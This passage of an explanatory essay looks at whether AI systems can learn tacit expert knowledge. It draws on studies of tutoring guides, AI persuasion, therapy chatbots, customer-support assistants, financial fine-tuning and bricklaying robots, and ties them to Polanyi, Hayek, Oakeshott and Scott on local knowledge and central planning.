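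In a preregistered experiment (one whose plan is filed in advance), 456 people who had never tutored maths each replied to five children's mistakes, with one of four guides or none. GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The researchers then measured how far the novices' average score fell below the experts' on the same mistakes.

| Guide | Novices | Points behind the experts |
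|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| Nine steps GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations | 85 | 0.48 |
| Three steps GPT-4o drew from the conversations | 94 | 0.46 |
| Three steps from interviews with experts | 87 | 0.43 |
| Eight steps GPT-4o drew from the conversations | 91 | −0.09 |

Novices with the eight steps scored about as well as the experts, though the margin of error runs from 0.78 points above the experts to 0.61 below. Relative to the experts, they scored 0.52 points higher than novices with the steps from the interviews, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The clear gain was in caring, at 0.82 points, while the difference in usefulness was small enough to be due to chance.

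Cho and colleagues take this as support for Polanyi's view that experts know more than they can tell, but the details suggest a simpler explanation. The nine steps from the interviews offer a choice of ten or so strategies, including "encourage the student", and as many purposes. Under GPT-4o's eight steps, the tutor starts by encouraging the student. Around 60% of the replies written with the eight steps opened with a phrase like "Great job" or "Good try", compared with around 40% of those written with the nine. When the researchers made GPT-4o compress its guide to three steps, no step was specifically about caring, and the advantage disappeared.

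A further test makes it doubtful that the experts' caring was impossible to put into words. GPT-4o wrote replies using various guides. Replies based on a page of general tips from an American college's tutoring centre, on correcting students positively, scored 0.31 points higher for caring than replies based on the eight steps, but 0.40 points lower for usefulness. So people had already written down how to sound caring, and the interviewed experts may not have thought it needed its own step. The examples seem to have added more about how to teach arithmetic, at least when the model was using the guide.

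GPT-4o graded the replies and also wrote three of the guides, which is an obvious weakness, but the pattern was similar when a different company's model did the grading. Eight people with tutoring experience rated 40 replies, and their rankings agreed well with GPT-4o's on caring (a correlation of 0.79) but less well on usefulness (0.54), so a real difference in usefulness could have gone undetected. The choice of guide explained only about 1% of the variation in how far novices fell short of the experts. Newer models gave broadly similar results when they wrote the guides and replies themselves, but guides from a weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, didn't help.

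No child read any of the replies. A child who hears "Great job!" after every wrong answer may stop believing the praise by the third week, and a test of single replies can't detect that.

### Persuading strangers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how AI and human persuaders affected the people they talked to. In four preregistered experiments, 6,923 people had text conversations with either an AI or a human, without being told which. In three of the experiments, the persuader argued for a position on British policy, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

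The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash prizes. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and the AI models shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The models beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points, though the canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. In the fourth experiment, canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for Save the Children asked people to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. They raised about 7 pence more per person than an unrelated chat did, while Claude Opus 4.6 raised about 21 pence more than the chat. People also rated Claude as more empathetic than the canvassers.

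The models' advantage in changing opinions came largely from volume. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the models produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. The models then did about as well as debaters who had practised against the AI, who were very good persuaders. But giving people many facts quickly is a narrow part of dealing well with them, and it would not help a nurse calm many patients.

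Five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that all the persuaders were strangers to the people they tried to persuade. A friend or a family doctor might do better.

### A chatbot as therapist

Therapy comes closer to an actual relationship, since it continues over weeks and patients talk about themselves. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use a chatbot called Therabot or join a waiting list. Dartmouth, which built Therabot, announced in *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that users' symptoms improved significantly,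 and that users reported trusting it and communicating with it about as well as people do with a mental health professional.

The trial measured this with a questionnaire on the "therapeutic alliance", meaning how far patient and therapist agree on the goals of treatment and how to reach them, and how strong their bond is. Alliance is one of the best predictors of whether therapy works, so a good score for a chatbot is impressive. But the people on the waiting list had no therapist to rate, so the trial couldn't compare Therabot's score with that of a human treating similar patients. It also couldn't show that the alliance caused the improvement.

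Only the patient fills in the questionnaire. *A bridge, not a destination*, a study of YouTube viewers' opinions of AI therapy, raises the possibility that a high score reflects qualities the user projects onto the chatbot rather than a mutual relationship. Patients can also misjudge a human therapist, and may still get better.

A chatbot's lack of a stake in the patient may even help in some cases. *Anna vs. Judith*, a trial of two AI-delivered therapies for social anxiety, cites evidence that people who know an AI can't judge them are less afraid of being evaluated and tell it more. A shy patient might tell a chatbot in the first week what they would tell a human therapist only in the tenth. So some benefits of therapy don't require both sides to have a stake, although those would hardly have been enough for Tracy.

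### Changing therapists halfway

The tutoring and persuasion studies show that language models already have considerable general skill with people, at least in writing. But neither study involved anyone who knew the other person. Therabot's users did talk to it repeatedly. It may have helped them partly by learning about them, or it may have said much the same sensible things to everyone.

Researchers could test whether knowing a particular patient helps treatment by erasing a chatbot's records of half its patients midway through. If those patients then did worse than the others, what the chatbot had learned about them must have mattered. Another group of patients could switch human therapists midway, with the old therapist passing on full notes. If the notes made little difference and the patients had to start again, that would suggest that much of what a therapist knows about a patient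 never gets written down.

The relationship itself would be harder to test. Suppose a company replaced a patient's chatbot overnight with a different model that had the same record and manner. If the patient didn't notice, their answers to the questionnaire presumably wouldn't change. A patient who found out might still feel they had lost someone. Whether they had would depend on whether the old chatbot ever had a stake in them, and asking patients how they feel can't settle that.

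## Learning from examples what experts cannot say

Language models became good at tutoring and persuasion without anyone writing out the rules for either. Their developers gave them examples and corrected their mistakes. The builders of expert systems struggled because they needed experts to explain what they knew. With this method, an expert only has to do the job where a machine can record it, or judge whether somebody else has done it well.

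### Teaching a network about dough

Suppose a baker can tell when dough is ready for the oven but can't say how. An engineer asks her to sort some pieces into "ready" and "not ready". He measures how far each piece has risen (*x*₁) and how quickly a fingerprint in it springs back (*x*₂), both on a scale from 0 to 3. The simplest kind of neural network multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds the results, and turns the total into a probability *p* that the dough is ready:

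*z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

*p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Both weights start at zero, so the network gives every piece a 50% chance. The first piece has risen fully (*x*₁ = 3) and springs back slowly (*x*₂ = 1), and the baker calls it ready. If *y* is 1 for "ready" and 0 for "not ready", the network's error is *p* − *y* = −0.5. With the usual way of scoring such errors, training lowers each weight by the error times its own measurement, times the step size, here 0.5:

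*w*₁ ← 0 − 0.5 × (−0.5) × 3 = 0.75

*w*₂ ← 0 − 0.5 × (−0.5) × 1 = 0.25

The network now gives this piece a 92% chance of being ready, but a quicker spring raises its estimate when it should lower it. The next piece has hardly risen (*x*₁ = 1) and springs back faster (*x*₂ = 2), and the baker says it isn't ready. The network had given it a 78% chance, so the same calculation moves the weights to about 0.36 and −0.53. The first piece now gets 64% and the second 33%, so both are on the right side of 50%.

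The weight on springing back has become negative, though neither the baker nor the engineer set it that way. This matches the advice many bakers give, that dough needs longer if it springs straight back.

Anyone can read the rule off two weights, but large networks have billions, arranged in layers so that each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. The input can be a photograph, and nobody has to choose what to measure in it, because the early layers come to respond to whatever features reduce the error. The backpropagation algorithm works backwards from the error to calculate how each weight should change. As with AlphaZero's chess, the skill is spread over many weights, and usually no single weight stands for anything a baker would recognise.

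To learn a skill without stated rules, a network needs either data that contains traces of the skill, such as the baker's verdicts, or a signal of success that it can learn from by trial and error.

The idea that a signal of success might be enough goes back to an old dispute. Plato's *Meno* asks how anyone can look for an answer they don't already know. Polanyi thought people must have a tacit sense of the answer before they find it. Herbert Simon replied in 1976 that a searcher needs only a way to generate candidates and a test to recognise a solution. He also thought people could state the rules of thumb that guide a good search.

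Chuma and colleagues argue that later AI systems support only the first part of Simon's view. In AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves theorems, a network proposes steps and a proof checker accepts or rejects the result. Training makes the network more likely to propose successful steps. The test is completely explicit, but what the network has learned about which steps are promising is in its weights, and nobody can state it. On their account, the tacit part of the work remains, but the test has moved it into the network.

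### Polanyi's paradox

Economists used to treat unstated skill as a limit on automation. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, Autor (2014) pointed out that nobody can write a program for a task without understanding its steps, and that people do many things without knowing the steps. He called this "Polanyi's paradox". His examples included cracking an egg on the edge of a bowl, identifying a bird from a glimpse, writing a persuasive paragraph and developing a hypothesis.

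The paradox helped explain which jobs computers had taken over. Autor cites William Nordhaus's estimate that the cost of computation had fallen at least 1.7 trillion-fold since people did it by hand. That fall made it very cheap to automate work that followed explicit rules, such as bookkeeping and clerical work, and employment in those mostly middle-wage jobs shrank. Jobs grew at both ends of the pay scale, where the work needed either adaptability or abstract judgement.

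In 2014, Autor thought the remaining obstacles were immense, but he noted that computer scientists hoped to get around them by building machines that learn from human examples. They have largely succeeded. Language models write more persuasive paragraphs than champion debaters do, and phone apps identify birds. Polanyi's paradox still applies to conventional programming, but we can no longer use it to predict where automation has to stop.

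Such machines can learn to match people's judgments without inferring the rules that people tacitly apply, although Autor described them as inferring those rules. The dough network could use fingerprints and agree with the baker every time, even if she ignores them and goes by the smell.

### Passing on the habits of the best workers

If a network can learn a skill from experts who can't explain it, the network might also pass that skill on to beginners. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, looked for this effect among 5,172 technical support agents at a large American software company. The agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered small businesses' questions by text chat. A typical chat lasted 40 minutes, much of it spent working out what was wrong.

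The company introduced an assistant built on one of OpenAI's GPT models. Its makers had fine-tuned it on past conversations, labelled with whether the agent had solved the problem, how long it took, and whether the company rated that agent a top performer. Training can favour habits common among the best agents, such as asking more questions before settling on a diagnosis, even if nobody has noticed them. During a chat, the assistant suggested replies and links to technical documents. Only the agent could see these suggestions, and he or she was free to ignore them.

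Agents gained access at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, because the company could train only a few at once. The researchers compared how each agent's results changed after the agent got the assistant with changes over the same months among agents without it. This was better than comparing the two groups' results directly, because the agents who got access had already been more productive before they got it.

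With the assistant, agents solved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents improved by about 30%, and assisted agents with two months' experience did as well as unassisted agents with more than six. The most skilled and experienced agents got slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

One would expect that pattern if the assistant was passing on the top performers' habits, since the top performers already had them. Two other findings support this explanation. When the software stopped giving suggestions during outages, agents who had been using it still did better than before they got it, especially those who had followed its advice closely. So they had learned something and weren't just copying. Less skilled agents also began to word their messages more like skilled agents, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence only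 suggestive.

The assistant also improved agents' English and found documents for them, which would help beginners most even if it had learned nothing from the top performers. The researchers didn't compare it with an assistant trained without the top performers' conversations, which would have been the most direct test. Some of the best agents' practice probably did spread, but we can't tell from the study how much of the 15% came from that.

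*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a later field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, which found a larger problem among the best workers. Having an AI assistant improved customers' ratings of the weaker customer-service agents but lowered their ratings of the top fifth. The assistant more likely harmed the top agents' work by disrupting their routine than by giving them bad advice, because they used it less than the others did and followed it less closely. The result is therefore only weak evidence about whether the AI had learned what they knew.

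Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the top agents followed the assistant's suggestions more and more, even though this made their conversations slightly worse. They worry that if the best agents stop working out their own solutions, future versions of the assistant will have fewer good examples to learn from.

### What an investor finds relevant

Bridgewater, an American hedge fund, ran a closer comparison between telling a model what experts think and training it on their judgements. Its investors can tell at once which documents are worth reading, but they struggle to explain how. For instance, they would skip an article on President Trump's claim to Greenland but read one on his threat of new tariffs against China, although both concern geopolitics and finance.

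Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* describes six routine tasks. In three of them, a model had to judge whether a document was relevant, for example to a particular question or the likely direction of interest rates. In the other three, it had to separate new material from standard text that appears in every issue. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with the investors'.

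The staff first gave general-purpose models only a statement of each task, then instructions the experts had written. They also fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3-235B, using a service from the company Thinking Machines. They rewarded the model for correct answers when it attempted the tasks, so nobody had to give it reasons. Thinking Machines published a version of the account that includes the scores at each stage of training.

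| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| General models, bare statement of the task | about 50% |
| General models, experts' instructions | mid-70s |
| Best general model, best instructions | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-235B before fine-tuning | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-235B after basic fine-tuning | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-235B after improved fine-tuning | 84.7% |

The fine-tuned model made about 30% fewer mistakes than the best general model and passed the 80% threshold that investors said they needed to trust it in their daily work. Bridgewater's explanation is that instructions can convey only what an expert can put into words.

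But the table also shows that the experts put a lot into words. Better prompts raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points, although O'Connor wrote in a newspaper column, *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?*, that they hadn't worked. One of the most useful prompts was an instruction to distinguish relevant and interesting stories from relevant but dull ones, such as news of a small company's share offering. Fine-tuning then raised the best score by another 6.5 points. So a good part of the investors' judgement was unstated mainly because nobody had tried to state it, and a smaller part couldn't be put into words even when they tried.

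The quality of the examples mattered too. Bridgewater started with labels from cheaper workers who weren't investors. Many of these labels were wrong, so models trained on them did badly. To save the investors' time, the staff trained a model on the faulty labels and sent the investors only the documents where the model's output still differed from the worker's label.

The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out that both companies have a commercial interest in the result. Bridgewater also doesn't report how often two of its investors agree with each other, so it is hard to tell how close 84.7% comes to human performance. And the test measures agreement with the investors, not whether their choices lead to better investments. Picking stocks is one of Kahneman and Klein's examples of a task in which experts' intuitions deserve little trust, so a model could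 learn an investor's taste perfectly and still be no better at choosing investments.

### A movement the bricklayers didn't mention

Support chats and financial documents are already text. Manual crafts leave fewer records, and a finished product, such as a brick wall, may reveal little about how somebody made it. The Dutch company Monumental, which builds bricklaying robots, began by interviewing bricklayers. According to La Nación's *El desafío de aprender de la experiencia humana*, the answers were often no more helpful than "I've always done it like that".

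Hours of video helped Monumental notice that bricklayers vibrate their hand slightly as they press a brick into the mortar, which works the mortar into the brick's pores and makes a stronger bond. The company designed its robots to do the same.

This resembles Tanaka's discovery of the twisting stretch more than the dough network. Once the skill was recorded, people spotted the movement, described it and built it into a machine. *Researchers using AI to learn from expert bricklayers* (University of Waterloo, 2017) describes a similar case in Canada, where motion sensors and AI software revealed that expert bricklayers move in ways that limit the strain on their joints. The experts couldn't describe these techniques, but instructors could now teach them to apprentices. Both cases suggest that some somatic knowledge can be put into words once somebody measures it.

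IO+'s *How Monumental taught robots to think like masons* (2026) reports that Monumental's fleet of more than 150 robots has built over 100 homes in the Netherlands and Britain. At first the robots couldn't build corners, so Monumental paid human masons to do it. The robots now build corners but still stop for a mason to install the lintel, the beam above a door or window.

Other parts of the robots' skill do come from examples. *What bricklaying has taught Monumental about robots in construction* (Wessling, 2026) describes how the company learned, a few weeks before an early job, that the bricks would be pitch black. The robots' vision model had trained on red bricks and some lighter ones, and it couldn't recognise black ones until the company retrained it. An apprentice who had only ever seen red bricks would have recognised them. Salar al Khafaji, Monumental's chief executive, thinks the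 answer is to collect examples covering more colours, climates and countries. That works if the variety is limited, or if the model eventually learns what bricks have in common apart from colour.

### Whether the network has tacit knowledge

A machine that does what a skilled person does may not do it in the same way, and some philosophers think this matters for whether it has tacit knowledge. Martin Davies proposed three conditions in a 1990 paper on neural networks:

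- Semantic description: the system's inputs and outputs stand for something, such as letters and sounds.
- Causal systematicity: when several of its responses fit one pattern, a single inner mechanism is responsible for all of them.
- Syntactic structure: the inputs that fit the pattern share some physical feature that this mechanism can respond to.

Reading aloud illustrates Davies's conditions. One machine could play a separate recording for each written word. It would begin "bat", "bin" and "bug" with the same sound, but only because each recording happens to begin that way. A second machine could have one component that turns the letter *b* into that sound. The two would behave identically on familiar words, but only the second would tacitly know the rule, in Davies's sense. Damage would reveal the difference, because breaking the component would spoil every word with a *b*, while losing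 the recording of "bat" would spoil only that word.

Davies denied that neural networks have tacit knowledge of this kind. A network can give all the right answers by using different combinations of connections for different cases, so that no single mechanism produces the pattern. The philosopher Céline Budding disagrees about large language models. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), she accepts Davies's definition but argues that features of their architecture allow them to satisfy all three conditions.

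It is easiest to see how a language model could have syntactic structure. The model first turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers that is the same wherever that word occurs, so later parts of the network have something constant to respond to. Causal systematicity is harder to establish, but researchers can test for it by altering a model. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues changed a small part of a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It also did so when questions were worded differently, which suggests that a shared mechanism produced those answers. But in 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues found that such edits often fail to carry over to other facts that ought to change with them. So the evidence better supports Budding's claim that models *can* have tacit knowledge in this sense than the claim that they have it about everything they get right.

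Davies's definition also leaves out much of what Polanyi and Collins meant by tacit knowledge, since it doesn't require a body, a master to learn from or a society to take part in. Mastering a skill doesn't require tacit knowledge in Davies's sense either. A machine with a recording of every word would read aloud perfectly without it. In practice, though, a single mechanism is useful because, unlike a collection of recordings, it works on words that are new to the machine. Monumental's vision model presumably lacked a single mechanism for recognising bricks regardless of colour.

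Like human experts, language models readily explain how they reached an answer. But Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) say in *Explainability of Large Language Models* that it is still unclear whether those explanations accurately describe what happened inside the model. An engineer who wanted to know how the network judges dough would probably learn little by asking it.

### Skills without a usable trace

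Ioannis Antonoglou, a co-founder of the AI company Reflection AI, complains that many workplaces record what people produce but not how they decide, as Neely (2026) reports in *Data captures the output, not the work (Semafor)*. For example, a firm keeps the contract but not the phone call in which somebody made the real decision, or the reason a senior manager rang one client before another.

Firms could record more of their workers' activity, unless workers choose to withhold what they know, but a recording can still miss what matters. A video shows a bricklayer's hand vibrating, but measuring how hard it presses would take a force sensor. No sensor would record what a salesperson remembers about a customer while deciding what to offer. Asking experts to explain their decisions afterwards helps only partly. In *Automation's appetite for human traces*, Oderinwale describes the reasons they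 give as a "lossy reconstruction" of their judgement.

A model can learn a skill without any record of how people work if it can practise and find out how well it did, as AlphaZero did with chess. But AlphaZero could play millions of games, and the rules determined the result of each one. Neither a trainee nurse nor a machine can try out a million ways of breaking bad news to real patients. A machine could practise on simulated patients, but their reactions may be wrong in the ways that matter for learning the skill.

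Where no automatic test exists, experts can grade the model's attempts, for instance by judging whether a design is attractive or how well a research project was carried out. The model can then learn standards that the experts can apply but not state. It also learns their mistakes, because it gets no credit for correct work that they wrongly mark down.

Work with vague criteria and distant results is harder still. Oderinwale's examples are the scientist, the philosopher and the statesman. A diplomat may negotiate only a handful of major treaties in a career. Their effects may take decades to appear, and nobody finds out what would have happened on different terms. Filming every meeting wouldn't supply those results, but the diplomat doesn't have them either. On Kahneman and Klein's account, she may therefore have no reliable sense of which treaties will last, and there may be no such skill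 for a machine to learn. She gets much quicker feedback on whether the other side is about to give way, so she may well have a real skill at judging that, and films of the meetings would contain some trace of it.

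## Local knowledge and the limits of central plans

A machine could learn from films of a diplomat's meetings only if somebody supplied them, and most people never send anyone a record of what they know. Critics of government planning wrote about this problem long before machine learning. Michael Oakeshott, Friedrich Hayek and James C. Scott all denied, for different reasons, that a central authority could gather everyone's practical knowledge. An AI could overcome some of their objections more easily than others.

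### Oakeshott's cookery book

Oakeshott, an English political philosopher, argued in his 1947 essay "Rationalism in Politics" that every skilled activity involves both technical and practical knowledge. Technical knowledge can be put into rules. Oakeshott's examples, which Falck repeats in *Romanticism in Politics*, are the Highway Code for motorists and the cookery book for cooks. Practical knowledge exists only in use, and a learner picks it up by working beside someone who has it. Oakeshott's "rationalist" believes technical knowledge is the only kind, and so expects to be able to run a country by following a book.

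Education State's *Rationalism in Education* (2015) reproduces a passage that shows he was worried that apprenticeship was dying out. He didn't much mind people learning the piano or farm management by correspondence course.

This claim, like Ryle's and Polanyi's, is about what can be stated, so it doesn't rule out one person, or one machine, learning many crafts by apprenticeship. It also isn't an argument for free markets. Oakeshott thought that Hayek's plan to resist all planning was better than the opposite but belonged to the same style of politics.

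### Hayek's man on the spot

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, was mainly interested in knowledge that is often easy to state. A shipper knows that a steamer is about to leave half empty, and a foreman knows that one of his machines is standing idle. Either could say so in a sentence. But millions of people know things like this, and the facts soon go out of date. Hayek's argument runs roughly as follows:

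1. Using resources well depends on the particular circumstances of time and place, which keep changing.
2. Only a few people, usually those on the spot, know about each of these circumstances.
3. A central authority would have to work from statistics, which lump together things that differ in location, quality and other details.
4. Those details often determine the right decision.
5. So the authority has to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".
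6. He also needs to know how his choices affect everybody else, and he can learn enough about this from prices.

An invented example shows how prices do this. An electronics firm and a bell foundry both use tin and copper. The electronics firm could give up 3 kg of copper for 1 more kg of tin and produce as much as before. The foundry could give up 1 kg of tin for 1 more kg of copper and do the same. If the foundry trades 1 kg of tin for 2 kg of the electronics firm's copper, both gain. The metals are in their best use only when no such swap remains, which means that tin can replace copper at the same rate in every firm.

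A planner who knew every firm's rate could order all the right swaps. But if tin costs twice as much as copper, each firm will adjust what it buys until its own rate is two, without knowing that the other firm exists. If a tin mine closes, the price rises and both firms use less tin, even if neither hears about the mine.

### Scott and the spruce forest

Scott, a political scientist and anthropologist, argued in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that governments make societies "legible", meaning easy to record and control from a distance, through measures such as surnames, standard weights and land registers. He used the Greek word *metis* for practical knowledge fitted to one place and its changing conditions. For example, a ship's captain can cross an ocean using general rules of navigation, but hands over near port to a local pilot who knows the currents and sandbanks. Scott thought that ambitious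 plans often destroy the metis they depend on.

His first example is German scientific forestry, which began in the eighteenth century. Officials wanted to know how much timber their forests held, but natural forests were untidy and hard to measure. Over time, foresters cleared many of them and planted straight rows of Norway spruce or Scots pine, all the same age. They also removed the undergrowth so that lumberjacks could move about.

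DeLong (1999) recounts in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* that the owners made more money for about a century. But with the undergrowth and rotting wood gone, there were fewer insects, birds and mammals, and less to replenish the soil. Trees of the same age knocked each other over in storms, and any pest that attacked spruce could spread through the whole forest. Scott quotes a German forester, Richard Plochmann, who estimated that two or three generations of pure spruce cut production by 20 to 30%.

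The foresters mostly destroyed an ecosystem rather than anyone's knowledge, so the case is partly a metaphor. Tanzania is a more direct example. Between 1973 and 1976, its government moved about five million farmers and their families into planned villages. Many were left far from their fields or on unfamiliar soil, where much of their knowledge of their old land was useless.

| | What the centre lacks | Why it lacks it | Could one mind have it? |
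|---|---|---|---|
| Oakeshott | The practical side of a craft | Rules can't convey it | Yes, through an apprenticeship in each craft |
| Hayek | Facts about particular times and places | Too many people hold them, and they change too fast | Not all of them at once |
| Scott | Metis | Simplified records omit it, and plans can remove the conditions it grew up in | Only by long practice in each place |

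DeLong, an economist, thinks that Scott mostly repeats Hayek without giving him enough credit. Farrell (2007), in *DeLong, Scott and Hayek*, replies that Scott has good reasons to disagree with Hayek but doesn't develop them enough. Scott held that large markets simplify too. Nineteenth-century grain merchants in Chicago, for instance, sorted wheat into standard grades so that traders could buy it without knowing whose field it came from. Prices may let people get by without knowing about a distant mine, but they can also push a farmer to grow the same wheat as everyone else.

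### When general science wins

The economist Paul Seabright, reviewing *Seeing Like a State* for the London Review of Books in 1999, found two arguments in the book and thought only one was any good, the argument that planners often mistake a tidy appearance for success. Under a resettlement scheme in Ethiopia, for example, a farmer had to move a large, well-built house about twenty feet to align it with its neighbours.

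The bad argument is that all plans based on simplification and generalisation must fail. Seabright says this relies on an ambiguity in "fail". If a plan fails whenever it disappoints its keenest supporters, nearly every plan fails. If it fails only when the world would have been better off without it, then Soviet collectivisation failed and scientific agriculture didn't, yet Scott treats them as examples of the same thing. Seabright complains that even in the forestry case, Scott never says whether Germany would have been better off without scientific forestry.

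Local knowledge can also be wrong. Scott praises variolation, an old method of protecting people from smallpox by infecting them with material from a patient. Seabright replies that folk wisdom in many poor countries also allows people to cut umbilical cords with dirty, rusty sickles. He credits the dramatic fall in infant deaths almost entirely to modern hygiene and public health.

Seabright also tells the story of Aimé and Véronique Guibert, who had never made wine when they bought land in the Languedoc in the early 1970s. Two professors, one of wine-making and one of geology, told them that the site was ideal in theory and that science and hard work could produce a wine to match the best of Bordeaux. The Guiberts believed them, and a French guide compared their first declared vintage, the 1978, to Château Lafite. This is a slightly weaker example of success through theory alone than Seabright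 suggests, because the wine-making professor, Émile Peynaud, had spent decades advising Bordeaux châteaux and probably passed on some of his practical knowledge along with the theory.

The Green Revolution is a much more important example. In the 1940s, plant breeders generally thought they should develop a crop in the region where farmers would grow it. Norman Borlaug, an American working in Mexico, instead bred wheat at two sites about 1,000 kilometres apart, one near sea level and the other high in the mountains. He kept only the plants that did well at both. They turned out to be insensitive to day length, so farmers could grow them at many latitudes.

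Borlaug also crossed his wheat with short varieties descended from a Japanese one, because tall plants given a lot of fertiliser grow heavy heads of grain and topple over. India imported the new seed in the mid-1960s, and its wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970, a gain that generations of local experience had not matched.

The new crops still needed local knowledge. Robert Evenson and Douglas Gollin reported in 2003 that many varieties brought to sub-Saharan Africa from Asia and Latin America did not suit conditions there, and that larger gains came only after breeders developed varieties for the region. Seabright puts more of the blame for Africa's agricultural failures on social and institutional disasters. In Indonesia, heavy spraying of the new rice killed the spiders that ate a pest called the brown planthopper. The government banned 57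 pesticides in 1986 and later trained farmers to inspect their own fields and decide when to spray.

The wheat did better than the spruce partly because farmers found out quickly whether it worked. A farmer could sow one field with the new seed and compare the harvest with his neighbour's a few months later. The foresters had to wait about a century, by which time they had planted spruce nearly everywhere.

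### A planner with far more data

The planners Scott describes worked from maps and ledgers. An AI could have satellite images of every field, readings from soil sensors and records of every sale. A defender of central planning might therefore reply that the old planners had too little data, and that a system with enough of it would detect what the planners' categories left out.

Henry Farrell, a political scientist, takes this possibility seriously in Programmable Mutter's *High Modernism made our world*. He compares Silicon Valley's hope that algorithms will make the world more efficient and harmonious to the ambitions of Scott's planners. But Scott contrasted metis with *techne*, knowledge that people can express in hard-and-fast rules, and Farrell thinks language models are neither. He leaves open whether machine learning can capture tacit knowledge better than the planners' categories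 did. Results from models that learned from examples of support agents' and investors' work suggest that it sometimes can.

More data wouldn't have prevented every failure in Scott's book. DeLong retells the story of a French official, Victor Legrand, who ran the first railway from Paris to Strasbourg straight across a plateau, far from the populated valley of the Marne. The line was ruinously expensive. Legrand could easily have found out where people lived, but he gave it too little weight. The foresters, by contrast, had no precedent to consult, because nobody had yet grown several generations of pure spruce. Even a system trained on complete records of every European forest in 1800 would have had no example of what happened next, although it might have detected that smaller stands of a single species suffered more from pests.

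A further objection is that some knowledge doesn't exist until people act. Suppose tin becomes expensive, and the manager of a cannery tries a thinner coating and finds that the cans last just as long. Nobody knew this before the price rose, so no record could have contained it. Likewise, a family may not know how much they would pay to live by the sea until a house there comes up for sale. Hayek later called competition a "discovery procedure" for this sort of reason. The manners of a city's drivers, part of what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge, also change as people try things and others accept or reject them.

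A central system could run its own trials, but to find out what people would choose, it would have to give them real choices. It would then be using something like a market rather than replacing it. This is a strong argument against planning a whole economy in advance, but a weak one against the idea that a machine could learn to run a cannery, because the manager also learned about the thinner coating only by trying it.

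### Knowledge that workers keep to themselves

Hayek also noticed that others can use what a person knows only if they let that person make the decision or get the person's active cooperation. In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) asked whether American workers would cooperate if they knew AI could learn from records of their work.

In areas such as dealing with clients and managing projects, more than 80% of the 1,039 full-time workers in an online survey said they had at least some expertise that their employer hadn't documented, and at least 40% said they had a lot. About 60% had work-related information in their personal messages, and a similar share had some in their private AI chats.

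The researchers then showed everyone a two-minute video about AI at work. One version, assigned at random, also explained that AI systems can learn from recordings of employees. People who saw that version scored 35% higher on an index of unwillingness to share what they knew. They were also more inclined to say they would work more slowly or avoid monitored systems, but that difference could have been due to chance.

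People don't always do what they say in surveys, so in a later version of the study, researchers offered 971 people a $10 bonus for the use of their past survey data. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* reports that 41% of those who had seen the explanation about AI training refused, compared with 25% of the others. Workers also believed they had considerable control over how much of their knowledge employers could see, for instance by talking on channels the company doesn't monitor.

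Cullen and colleagues built a mathematical model to explain why workers might hold back. In a simplified version with a single worker who has no other job offer, her wage next year is

*w* = *b*(*y* − *a*)

Here *y* is the value of what she produces, *a* is the value of what the firm could produce without her by using an AI trained on this year's records, and *b* is the share of the difference she can bargain for. Suppose *y* is $100,000 and *b* is one half. Without AI, she earns $50,000. If an AI trained on her work could produce $60,000 worth without her, her wage falls to $20,000. She therefore has a reason to keep some of her methods to herself, which reduces this year's output and makes the AI worse. In the full model, this can leave even the firm worse off than it would be without the AI.

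The workers' favourite solution was for each to own and sell their own data. But if two workers know much the same things, a firm that has bought one worker's data has little need for the other's, so each sale weakens everyone else's bargaining position. In the model, workers do better if they own the data together and bargain as a group.

Workers may well overestimate how much they know that nobody has written down, and survey answers are a poor substitute for the secrets of a trade. Even among people who had seen the explanation, 59% accepted the $10. Employers may not even need workers' permission to collect what they know. Internet Policy Review's *When workers become ‘skills’* describes how Meta tracks its employees' keystrokes and mouse movements to train AI systems, and how Chinese firms have reportedly used former employees' chat histories and documents to train AI replacements. La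 Nación notes that Meta's staff objected strongly to the tracking. Workers' reluctance to share what they know is a real obstacle, but it concerns pay and trust rather than the nature of the knowledge, so a good enough deal might remove it.

### Ford's veteran engineers

Knowledge can also disappear because nobody asks for it in time. Ford had relied on AI to improve the quality of its cars. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Ford Rehires 350 Engineers After Finding AI Alone Wasn't Enough*, some of its most experienced engineers left before the company could use their knowledge in its automated systems. Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, said the company had mistakenly thought that introducing AI and adjusting its design requirements would be enough.

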